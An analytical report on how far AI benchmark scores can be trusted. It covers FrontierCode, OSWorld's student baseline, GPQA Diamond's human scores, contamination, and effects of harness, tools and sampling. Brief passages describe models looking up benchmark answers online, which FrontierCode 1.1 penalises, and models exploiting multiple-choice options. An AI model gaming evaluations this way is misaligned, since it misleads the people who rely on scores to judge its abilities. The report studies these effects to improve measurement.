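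In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on all three sets of FrontierCode tasks: 51.8 percent on the full 150, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. It scored 88.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierCode scores are lower partly because the grading is stricter, but also because the tasks are harder and their descriptions are shorter.

Lu and colleagues also claim an 81 percent improvement in grading accuracy, but define it inconsistently. In one place they mean a lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, and in another they mean fewer grading errors of both kinds than on other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

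A revision, FrontierCode 1.1, addressed the problem of models looking up answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader gives zero to runs that consulted pages containing the solution but allows other use of the internet. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. The scores of the eight models that Cognition lists for both versions span 10.7 points on version 1.1 and 27.8 points on version 2.0, so the new version separates these models more clearly.

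Version 2.0 emphasizes thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. OpenAI called something similar a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests for a SymPy function checked two problems that the issue did not mention. But Cognition says its thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent can infer from the instructions and the existing code.

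In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solutions in version 2.0 differ from the code that the projects merged. Cognition's reviewers often found special cases that the merged code didn't handle, and an AI agent found a security hole in one project's version. The standard is therefore often stricter than the one the human programmers had to meet.

FrontierCode has no human baseline either. To calibrate the grading, each original task's author had to write four solutions that would earn different scores between 0 and 100 percent. These solutions show that someone who knows the project well and wrote the criteria can meet them, but not how an experienced programmer new to the project would score on a first attempt. It is therefore unknown whether 45.5 percent is above or below human level.

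## What did passing the human score on OSWorld show?

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition of OSWorld, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". GPT-5.2 had scored 47.3 percent. The result was good evidence that GPT-5.4 could do most of a set of short desktop tasks, but weak evidence that it used a computer better than people do, because the lead was small enough to be due to chance and the human score came from students who had taken an older version of the test, in programs that were new to them. Later models have beaten the human score by margins too wide to be due to chance, but researchers still compare them with the same students' score.

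OpenAI cites the 2024 OSWorld paper for the human figure in a footnote, so the company had not tested people itself. heise online's *GPT-5.4*, a news report, repeated the comparison and added that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 72.7 percent at its release. An agent system from the company Simular had reached 72.6 percent earlier, in December 2025, according to the official results copied by Yutori. That system made ten attempts at each task, and a similar version limited to one attempt averaged 66.0 percent.

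### The students behind the human score

Xie and colleagues gave every OSWorld task to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or used the software. They noted how long each task took and whether the result was correct. The students' score of 72.36 percent corresponds to 267 of the 369 tasks. Their scores on the five groups of tasks also correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each task was attempted once.

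| Type of task | Tasks | Tasks the students solved | Students' score | GPT-4's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.0% | 20.8% |
| Office programs | 117 | 84 | 71.8% | 3.6% |
| Browser, email and video player | 78 | 55 | 70.5% | 25.6% |
| Code editor and image editor | 49 | 36 | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| Several programs together | 101 | 74 | 73.3% | 3.0% |

Half of the tasks took the students less than 112 seconds, but many took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, expects that much of the extra time went into learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. Students tested the same way on 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier test that uses only websites, got 88 percent right and took a median of 35 seconds per task.

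It is unclear why the students failed the other 102 tasks. Epoch AI, noting that the 2024 paper does not analyse their errors, assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. The students did about equally well on all five types of task, which would fit a cause that affects the whole benchmark, such as unclear wording. But the smallest type had only 24 tasks, so sizeable differences between types could have gone unnoticed.

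*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) describes how two graduate students worked out a short solution to each of the 369 tasks. They could consult the forum posts and tutorials that many tasks came from and, where the source was missing or unclear, the benchmark's own answers. They then carried out their solutions on the virtual machine, and the grader accepted every one. People have therefore scored both 72 and 100 percent on OSWorld, depending on what they knew beforehand.

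The models' situation is somewhere between the two. A model trained on internet text has probably read the manuals for these programs and some of the forum threads behind the tasks, which the first group of students had not. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as medium. A model could also look up the answers, because the virtual machine is connected to the internet and the files with the expected results are public. Epoch AI knew of no model that had downloaded them.

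### The 2025 revision

GPT-5.4 was tested on a different version of OSWorld from the one the students took. In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong research group behind OSWorld, published a revised edition, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people had spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some arose after the first release, as websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. Others had been there from the start, including graders that rejected correct work.

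One task, for example, is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An empty line separates them, and a sensible person might double-space it too or leave it alone. The revised grader accepts both. Another task was to set a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The benchmark's creators had classed it as impossible because the editor has no such setting, but an extension can do it. Anyone who completed the task with the extension would have been marked wrong.

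XLANG Lab says that it mainly changed the graders, to keep old and new scores comparable, and altered instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI says that the update changed most of the instructions, and that the team has since changed about another 10 percent. If the old wording made tasks needlessly hard, some of the apparent progress between model generations comes from the corrections.

The students' score stayed the same throughout. XLANG Lab reused the figure of about 72 percent from the original study to calculate that the best system of the time, which scored 60.76 percent, had reached 84.4 percent of human capability. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0 percent would be 119 percent of human capability, but the students never took the test that Claude Fable 5 took.

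The students would probably have scored higher on the revised test, since many of the repairs make the grader accept more correct answers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed attempts by AI agents on five computer-use benchmarks and found that 15.3 percent of the failures were the fault of the grader or the task. If the same share of the students' 102 failures were undeserved, they would have solved about 16 more tasks and scored almost 77 percent, above GPT-5.4's 75.0 percent. This is only an illustration, since people may fail for different reasons than agents do, but it shows that a modest number of grading errors would be enough to reverse the result.

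Test settings can also shift a model's score by more than its lead over the students. GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, scored 64.7 percent in OpenAI's first report and 74.0 percent with a new option that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100. The number of tasks also varies, because Xie and colleagues allow testers to skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, leaving 361.

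### A lead of nine or ten tasks

GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points over the students amounts to nine or ten of the test's 361 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points by the usual formula, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points in the students' favour to 9.0 points in the model's. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five.

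The formula doesn't account for the fact that other students might have done better or worse, or that a model's score changes from run to run. In Yutori's list, the few systems with repeated runs have standard deviations of up to 2.2 points, but most entries, including all the top ones, come from a single run. A paired comparison could reduce the error, but the revision changed too many tasks to allow one.

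A model's lead over the students is statistically significant only if the model scores about 79 percent or higher. The table shows the same calculation for later results.

| System | Score | Lead over the students (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7% | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 11.0 | 3.6 |
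| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 13.6 | 4.6 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 17.8 | 6.4 |

The bottom four leads are too large to be chance, and errors in the human score are also fairly unlikely to explain them. Claude Fable 5's lead would remain significant unless more than about 30 of the students' 102 failures were undeserved, roughly twice as many as Qian's audit would suggest. The best systems of mid-2026 therefore very likely do these tasks more reliably than computer science students using the programs for the first time.

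Newer models may be better still. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. However, they tested it on only 50 tasks, chosen to represent the whole benchmark, and gave partial credit, so the score cannot be compared directly with the students' 72.4 percent.

### What the tasks involve

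Epoch AI's review shows which skills these scores measure. One reviewer examined every task, and the other checked a random sample. They found the tasks realistic but mostly simple, and typically part of a larger job. The median task takes six steps, such as clicks or text entries. One six-step task is to colour the background of a picture green without changing the object in front. About 12 percent take more than 20 steps. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice English exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

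Many tasks need little use of the mouse. About 15 percent require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one, the user asks for help closing a frozen word processor from the command line. In about another 30 percent, a model can replace much of the clicking with a short program. To fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, a person would probably work by hand or use the spreadsheet's own functions. A model can write a few lines of Python instead, and the grader checks only the finished file.

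Writing code is a legitimate way to use a computer, and an employer might well prefer it. But it means that a higher OSWorld score can come from better programming rather than a better grasp of what is on the screen. Epoch AI found that systems with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to mouse and keyboard. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent has such a tool. Systems without one can still program. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no code tool.

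About 10 percent of the tasks have serious errors, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some errors cause the grader to reject correct work. In one task, the user asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the grader also requires the pickup and drop-off times to be set to noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27. Other errors cause the grader to accept incorrect work. In one task, the user says a spreadsheet's cells are too large and asks to zoom out a little, but the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 percent.

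If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90 percent, which the Intelligence-Indeed Agent has already reached. The real maximum is probably higher because, as with the SWE-bench tests, models can pass some of the faulty tasks. The benchmark also still distinguishes some of the leading systems. The first and fifth in Yutori's list are 7.4 points apart, or 2.9 standard errors. But Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by only 2.6 points, the same inconclusive margin that GPT-5.4 had over the students.

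About another 10 percent of the tasks rely on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible without anyone editing the benchmark. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. Its grader checks for specific elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code, and would reject every answer if the site changed its layout. The students took the test in 2024 and the models in 2026, so they may have faced different versions of these websites.

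### The text-box task

Faults and ambiguity are hard to separate. In one OSWorld task, the model must align the first text box on slide 3 of a presentation to the right, the one on slide 4 to the centre and the one on slide 5 to the left. This could mean moving each box across the slide or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes are grouped together, so the "first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group.

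One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought this task was too ambiguous to be fair. The other guessed that the user wanted to align the text within the top box of each group, which is what the grader checks for. The reviewers found many tasks like this, where working out what the user meant was by far the hardest part. A good assistant needs that skill, but a model that can operate the program may still fail because it chose a different reasonable interpretation.

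The reviewers also noticed that people who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find such instructions too unclear to follow. The human baseline came from students who were new to the software, so an office worker who formats presentations every week might do better on the text-box task.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28 percent of the tasks, because the students solved the other 72 percent. But some students may have guessed correctly on ambiguous tasks, as one of the reviewers did, so the true share could be higher.

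### Steps and time

A completed task counts the same toward the success rate whether it took 30 seconds or half an hour. Abhyankar and colleagues measured how long agents available in 2025 took. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate a person with basic computer experience could do in under 30 seconds. On a task to create a user account with access to a single folder, one agent took over 40 minutes and another took almost twice as long. The agents spent most of the time on calls to large language models, which planned each action and checked the result. These calls slowed as the task went on because each prompt contained the history of all earlier steps.

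The solutions in OSWorld-Human contain the fewest steps the graduate students considered necessary, from an average of 2.8 in GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program. Abhyankar and colleagues compared them with the steps recorded for 16 agents, using what they call a weighted efficiency score:

WES = (average of r × H / A) × (1 − F / L)

For each task, r is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, H is the minimum number of steps, and A is the number the agent took. F is the average number of steps in the agent's failed attempts, and L is its step limit. An agent that solved every task in the fewest possible steps would score 100 percent.

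The best of the 16 agents completed 41.4 percent of tasks but had an efficiency score of 15.6 percent. The efficiency score fell to 9.6 percent when consecutive actions that need no new look at the screen, such as clicking on a field and typing in it, counted as one step. Dividing 41.4 by these two scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, and Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

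That conclusion overstates the waste, because the efficiency score includes a penalty for failed tasks. If the agent's failed attempts averaged 20 steps out of an allowed 50, the penalty would multiply its score by 0.6, and without it the score would be 26 percent instead of 15.6. On the tasks it solved, the agent would have used only about 1.6 times the minimum number of steps. That minimum is also demanding, since it comes from people who had already looked up the solution. The students who set the 72.4 percent baseline surely took extra steps too.

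Agents have since become much faster. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 90 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 5 took 86 seconds while scoring 87.6 percent. The students' median was 112 seconds, and their average must have been higher because some tasks took 15 minutes or more. The tasks were not the same, but the fastest models now seem to be at least as quick as the students, partly because they send several actions in a single reply. When GPT-6 Astra was limited to one action per reply at its highest setting, its score stayed at 91.6 percent, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

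Models with the same success rate can differ greatly in speed and cost. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the 50 tasks but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score in about the same time but cost $0.11 per task instead of $0.71.

The success rate also doesn't show how an agent reached its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to check whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent this way, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Common problems included wrong clicks and actions that served none of the subgoals.

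### Results on other desktop tests

A model that has learned to operate a computer should also do well on tasks outside OSWorld. *OpenComputer* (2026), a desktop benchmark with a wider range of software, tested GPT-5.4 and several smaller models. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3 percent of the tasks, not far below its 75.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified. The small open model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B fell from 52.3 to 5.7 percent, and EvoCUA-8B from 46.1 to 10.9 percent.

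The fall from 52 to 6 percent suggests that the smaller models had learned to handle OSWorld's particular programs and types of task. Harder tasks could explain some of these losses, since they tend to lower weak models' scores most. If one of the smaller models had passed 72.4 percent on OSWorld, the comparison with the students would have been even less informative than it was for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's result is therefore better evidence of its progress over GPT-5.2 than of its standing relative to people. It scored 27.7 points higher than GPT-5.2, a gain of about eight standard errors. Sharper screenshots may account for some of that gain, but the same change raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by only 9.3 points. The gain and the OpenComputer result together establish that GPT-5.4 was much better than its predecessor at short, everyday tasks in common desktop programs. Most of those tasks take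 a person a few minutes, whereas the median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

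## What does a score of 95 percent on GPQA Diamond mean?

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores have saturated. The top score on its list, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 95.45 percent, is close to the test's ceiling and well above every human score people cite. But the best-known human scores come either from a different set of questions or from the same answers used to select Diamond's questions. The test also covers only a small part of scientific work.

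### How experts wrote and checked the questions

A specialist wrote each question with four options and an explanation of the correct one. A second expert in the same field then answered it and gave feedback, and the writer could revise it. A third expert answered the revised version, and three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with access to the web. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the project cost about $120,000.

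The experts' answers were also a check on the questions. If an expert independently reaches the writer's answer, the question probably has one correct answer. If the expert reaches a different answer, the expert could be wrong or the question could be flawed.

This process produced the extended set. The main set leaves out 98 of its questions, which did worse in the checks. For Diamond, both experts had to answer correctly and at most one of the three non-experts could, as Vals AI explains. People often overlook an exception that allowed one expert to be wrong if that expert had clearly made a mistake and the other had answered correctly.

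### Where the human scores come from

On the extended set, the experts gave the question writer's answer 65 percent of the time. GPQA's creators then read the experts' comments on the other 35 percent. In a quarter of these cases, the expert described a mistake of their own, such as a careless slip. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points and gives the often-quoted 74 percent. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* incorrectly says that this figure discounts flawed questions.

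The reference site LabIndex gives a separate expert score of 81.3 percent for Diamond. It also describes a model score of 94.3 percent as 24 points above experts with doctorates, which implies that the experts scored about 70 percent. LabIndex names no source for this lower figure, but it probably comes from OpenAI, which recruited people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions for the launch of its o1 model in 2024.

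| Score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled people from other fields, with web access | Extended set |
| 65% | Experts in the question's field | Extended set |
| 74% | The same experts, with admitted mistakes counted as correct | Extended set |
| About 70% | People with doctorates, probably recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 81.3% | The original expert checkers | Diamond |

People often cite these figures for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives 65 and 34 percent as the human scores on the 198 Diamond questions.

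### Why the original answers can't give a fair score on Diamond

If all the questions were equally hard and every expert had a 65 percent chance of answering each one correctly, two experts would both be right on about 42 percent of them (0.65 × 0.65). On a benchmark of only those questions, the two experts would each score 100 percent, but a new expert would still score 65 percent.

Diamond's expert score is 81.3 percent instead of 100 because of the exception for clear mistakes. If the score is the average of both experts' answers, one of the two was wrong on 74 of the 198 questions. The selection rule kept this average from falling below 50 percent, however hard the questions were.

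The same effect lowers the non-experts' score. If each non-expert had a 34 percent chance of answering any question correctly, keeping only the questions that at most one of three had solved would reduce their score to 20 percent, even though those questions were no harder. The selection therefore creates part of the gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond.

In reality the questions differ, and the selection favours those that are clearly worded and that experts can answer. New experts would probably score higher on Diamond than the 65 percent scored on the extended set, but lower than the 81.3 percent scored by the people whose answers decided the selection. OpenAI's figure of about 70 percent fits that expectation. If it comes from newly recruited experts, it is the fairer comparison, although OpenAI published little about how it tested them.

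### A lead of 14 points

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score is 14 points above the experts' 81.3 percent. By the usual formula, the standard error is 1.5 points for the model's score and 2.8 points for the experts' score, assuming one expert answer to each of the 198 questions. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the lead is about 4.5 standard errors. Compared with a human score of 70 percent, the lead would be 25 points, or about seven standard errors.

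Chance cannot plausibly explain either lead. The difference would lose statistical significance only if experts scored more than 90 percent on Diamond, which is less likely because the selection effect probably inflated the 81.3 percent. Optimistic reporting by developers does not explain the leads either, because independent testers produced the top scores. Developers' own GPQA scores also mostly match Epoch AI's reruns.

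However, the human figures are for individual experts working alone. A team might do much better, since even specialists in the same subfield know different things, and so might one expert with several days per question. By comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged only 66 seconds per question in Vals AI's test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4 percent, taking 20 seconds per question.

### Faulty questions and the ceiling

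Two experts can both reach the question writer's answer for the wrong reasons, so their agreement does not prove that a question is sound. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a study of how well models detect errors in reasoning, 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, reviewed solutions to all 198 Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers on seven. On several of these, one of the original checkers had also had doubts. If all seven answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5 percent.

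The true number of faulty questions could be higher or lower. The reviewers worked from solutions based on the writers' explanations, which may have led them to accept some subtle errors. But when two experts disagree, the question writer may still be right.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) instead used models' answers to look for errors in the answer key. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed (3.6 percent), compared with 4.6 percent of all the questions in its collection of benchmarks. On the flagged Diamond questions, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. Either the key is wrong or the option is very tempting, as GPQA's writers meant wrong options to be. Since only specialists could tell which, the audit counted the keys as correct.

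*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, suggests that such agreement is often a sign of a faulty answer key. It reports 94 questions that none of twelve models solved but at least eight answered the same way. An AI auditor that had not seen the models' answers found a problem with 59 of them. The share of faulty keys may be lower in GPQA, because its experts checked their questions unusually carefully.

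The best scores now match the estimated ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent, and LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects published results, lists 96.4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in a test by Epoch AI in October 2026. Each score corresponds to about 191 correct answers. The models may have missed some sound questions and chosen the expected answer to some faulty ones, so these scores do not show that they missed the seven disputed questions.

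High scores also limit how many answer keys can be wrong in a way that lowers the score of a model that answers honestly. If there were 14 such keys, that model could score at most 92.9 percent, but eleven models in Vals AI's list scored higher. Either fewer keys are wrong, or the models sometimes choose a wrong answer because the question writer expected it.

Models can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed question without having seen that answer. One GPQA physics question refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although only processes that act on states have such operators, and it also contains a wrong coefficient. One of the expert checkers nevertheless pointed out that a solver could find the expected answer by eliminating the options that break certain mathematical conditions. A model can thus score above the ceiling by working out what a careless writer meant,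 which is a useful skill but not knowledge of physics.

### Answering with the help of the options

Random guessing adds very little to a score of 95 percent. A model that solved 93.9 percent of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 95.5 percent. But the answer options also help in other ways. A model can calculate a result, find that no option matches and look for its mistake, or it can rule out three options without being able to derive the fourth.

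*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by removing the answer options. Two people judged that 126 of the Diamond questions were specific enough to have a single correct answer without the options. The researchers had 17 models answer in their own words, and another model compared each answer with the official one. Scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only about 60 percent. A model that knew 60 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70 percent with options, so guessing explains only about half of such a drop. The rest presumably came from information in the options.

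Those models were much weaker than the current leaders, and several were small ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano. The result therefore can't show what a model that scores 95 percent would do without options. Stronger models do seem to benefit from options too. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. They calculated how much of a model's score depends on seeing the options, beyond what guessing would add:

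E = A_MC − (A_FT + (1 − A_FT) / k)

Here A_MC is the score with options, A_FT is the score in free text, and k is the number of options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77 percent in free text across the benchmarks. With four options, guessing at random on the questions it missed would raise this to 83 percent. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90 percent with options. If o3 did too, the options raised its score by at least 7 points more than guessing would.

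The 7 points may be an overestimate because the free-text grader was strict. For example, it marked a number wrong if the model added incorrect digits, while a model with options can pick the closest one. But strict grading can't explain the whole difference, because when reasoning models succeeded only with options, they had picked the option closest to their own result in only about 23 percent of cases. The effect persists in newer models. In *From Small to Large*, twelve current models lost an average of 31.3 points on medical questions when the options were removed.

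A more serious concern is that models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 34 percent on SuperGPQA, a larger test that other researchers built with help from language models, compared with 10 percent for guessing. GPQA's creators took steps to prevent such shortcuts, and Chandak and colleagues report no comparable figure for GPQA.

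Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchMarker* that a test isn't always bad when a model can pick the right option without seeing the question. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can for the right reason. To tell the two apart, Balepur and colleagues ask the model to guess the missing question, then compare its guess with the real one.

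### Leaked questions

GPQA's questions and answers are public, so they can easily end up in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, found GPQA questions in web text, where blogs and papers quote them as examples.

A more direct leak occurred in 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) released its training data, and outsiders found paraphrased GPQA questions in it, including some from Diamond, in English and in German translation. GPQA has no training questions, but the website that hosts it labels the entire test set "train", the usual name for training data.

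The developers had not noticed anything unusual in the scores. The model's result on Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, with no jump when the leaked questions entered its training. Its scores on other tests rose by similar amounts, including 18.3 points on a coding test. The developers withdrew their GPQA results. Contamination can therefore be hard to detect from scores. The case also suggests that some paraphrased questions in a large body of training data may not raise a score much, although a larger model might have remembered more of them.

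Searching training data for exact copies would miss such leaks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports finding mathematics problems from one benchmark translated into Chinese, some reworded to ask for a different quantity derived from the original answer. It also reports finding longer problems that contained questions from Humanity's Last Exam and had the benchmark's answer as an intermediate step. The developers removed these problems before training, but other developers may search less thoroughly or not publish what they find.

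No one knows how many points contamination adds to the top scores on Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, researchers could disguise the code and measure how far scores fell. A comparable experiment on GPQA would need experts to write and check new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

### Evidence of real knowledge and reasoning

If models had mostly memorised the answers, extra time to think should help them little. Vals AI lists ten models both with and without extended reasoning before answering. Nine scored higher with it, by 4 to 23 points. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 79.6 to 85.9 percent, and Grok 4 Fast from 62.1 to 85.4 percent. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5 points lower. Part of the benefit may come from models making better use of the multiple-choice options, as Raman and colleagues found, but recall alone is a poor explanation for gains of this size.

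GPQA scores also track scores on SWE-bench, a very different test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models and found that a model with a 10-point higher score on SWE-bench tended to score about 5 points higher on GPQA. A general improvement in reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that tends to make newer models better at most things, including more training on tests.

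Newly written problems are stronger evidence, because their answers can't have leaked. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. A Google DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score by writing full proofs, with no answer options to choose from. This shows that AI systems can solve hard mathematics problems they have not seen before, but GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics.

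The evidence makes it very likely that the leading models know a great deal of graduate-level science and can apply it to unfamiliar questions. Memorised answers and help from the multiple-choice options could plausibly explain some of the 14-point lead over the expert checkers, but they could hardly explain the whole rise from GPT-4's 39 percent to 95 percent.

### What the questions leave out

Every GPQA question has an answer that its writer already knew and that can be worked out from the question's text and established science. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, find out what others have tried, design experiments and make sense of results that fit no theory, and GPQA doesn't test these skills. Its questions were also chosen so that a web search would do little to answer them, so skill in searching the literature barely affects the score.

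GPQA is also entirely text, whereas much scientific work depends on images and physical objects. In spring 2026, Epoch AI tested models on a simple visual task. It laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, numbered them, and asked the models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40 percent right. Epoch AI's informal trials suggested that a person could do the task in well under half an hour.

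Predicting the course of research is closer to a scientist's judgement about what to try next than answering GPQA questions is. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested this ability in models including GPT-5.4, which scores 91.7 percent on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's list. In one question, GPT-5.4 had to say whether any system had scored above 90 percent on a coding leaderboard by June 2025. It found evidence of scores of about 85 percent but answered yes, reasoning that progress had been fast. In longer answers, models often gave plausible technical detail but missed the approach the researchers had taken.

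## Can scores be compared across laboratories and model generations?

Published scores are comparable when testers use the same tasks and nearly the same set-up, but different laboratories often do not. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published scores on SWE-Bench Pro: 45.9, 51.4, 51.6 and 55.4 percent. The standard error of a score near 50 percent on the 731 public tasks is 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a spread of 9.5 points. Testers' scores agree much more closely on GPQA, where a model only has to read a question and choose a letter.

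### Harness and tools

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with the standard harness of Scale AI's leaderboard and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A harness controls which files and messages the model sees, runs its commands, shortens the record of earlier steps when it grows too long, and determines when to retry or stop. Changing the harness moved the model's score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models on Scale AI's harness at the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when similarly strong models do long tasks.

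By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The two results are compatible because the models in that analysis differed by about 45 points, while Zhang and colleagues' six models differed by fewer than five. Changing the harness will rarely lift a weak model above a strong one, but it can easily reorder the models at the top of a leaderboard.

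Some models are also more sensitive to the harness than others. Dan and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in three harnesses. GLM-5.3's best and worst scores were 0.9 points apart and Kimi K3's were 1.7 points apart, but Inkling scored 91.6 percent in one harness and 84.1 percent in another. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, so their scores had little room to differ. Their token use varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

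On other benchmarks the effect can be far larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in a coding harness and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar model rankings are under different harnesses, with values near 1 meaning that the rankings are largely the same. The value was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce the results of research papers, but 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The OnlineMind2Web value is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

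Adding just one tool, a search assistant called WarpGrep, raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, which was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Removing tools can also improve results. The software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80 to 100 percent by cutting its tools from 15 to two, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Reasoning effort, attempts and luck

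Testers can choose how long most current models reason before answering, and this setting changed GPQA scores by as much as 23 points in Vals AI's tests. Another setting, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. Temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2, a stronger model.

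Scores also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

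Developers can turn this variation into a higher score by allowing several attempts. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester has run a task m times and the model solved it c times, the task contributes

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model solves a task in three of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 contain no success, so the task counts as 0.92 on a best-of-five score and only 0.3 on a single-attempt score.

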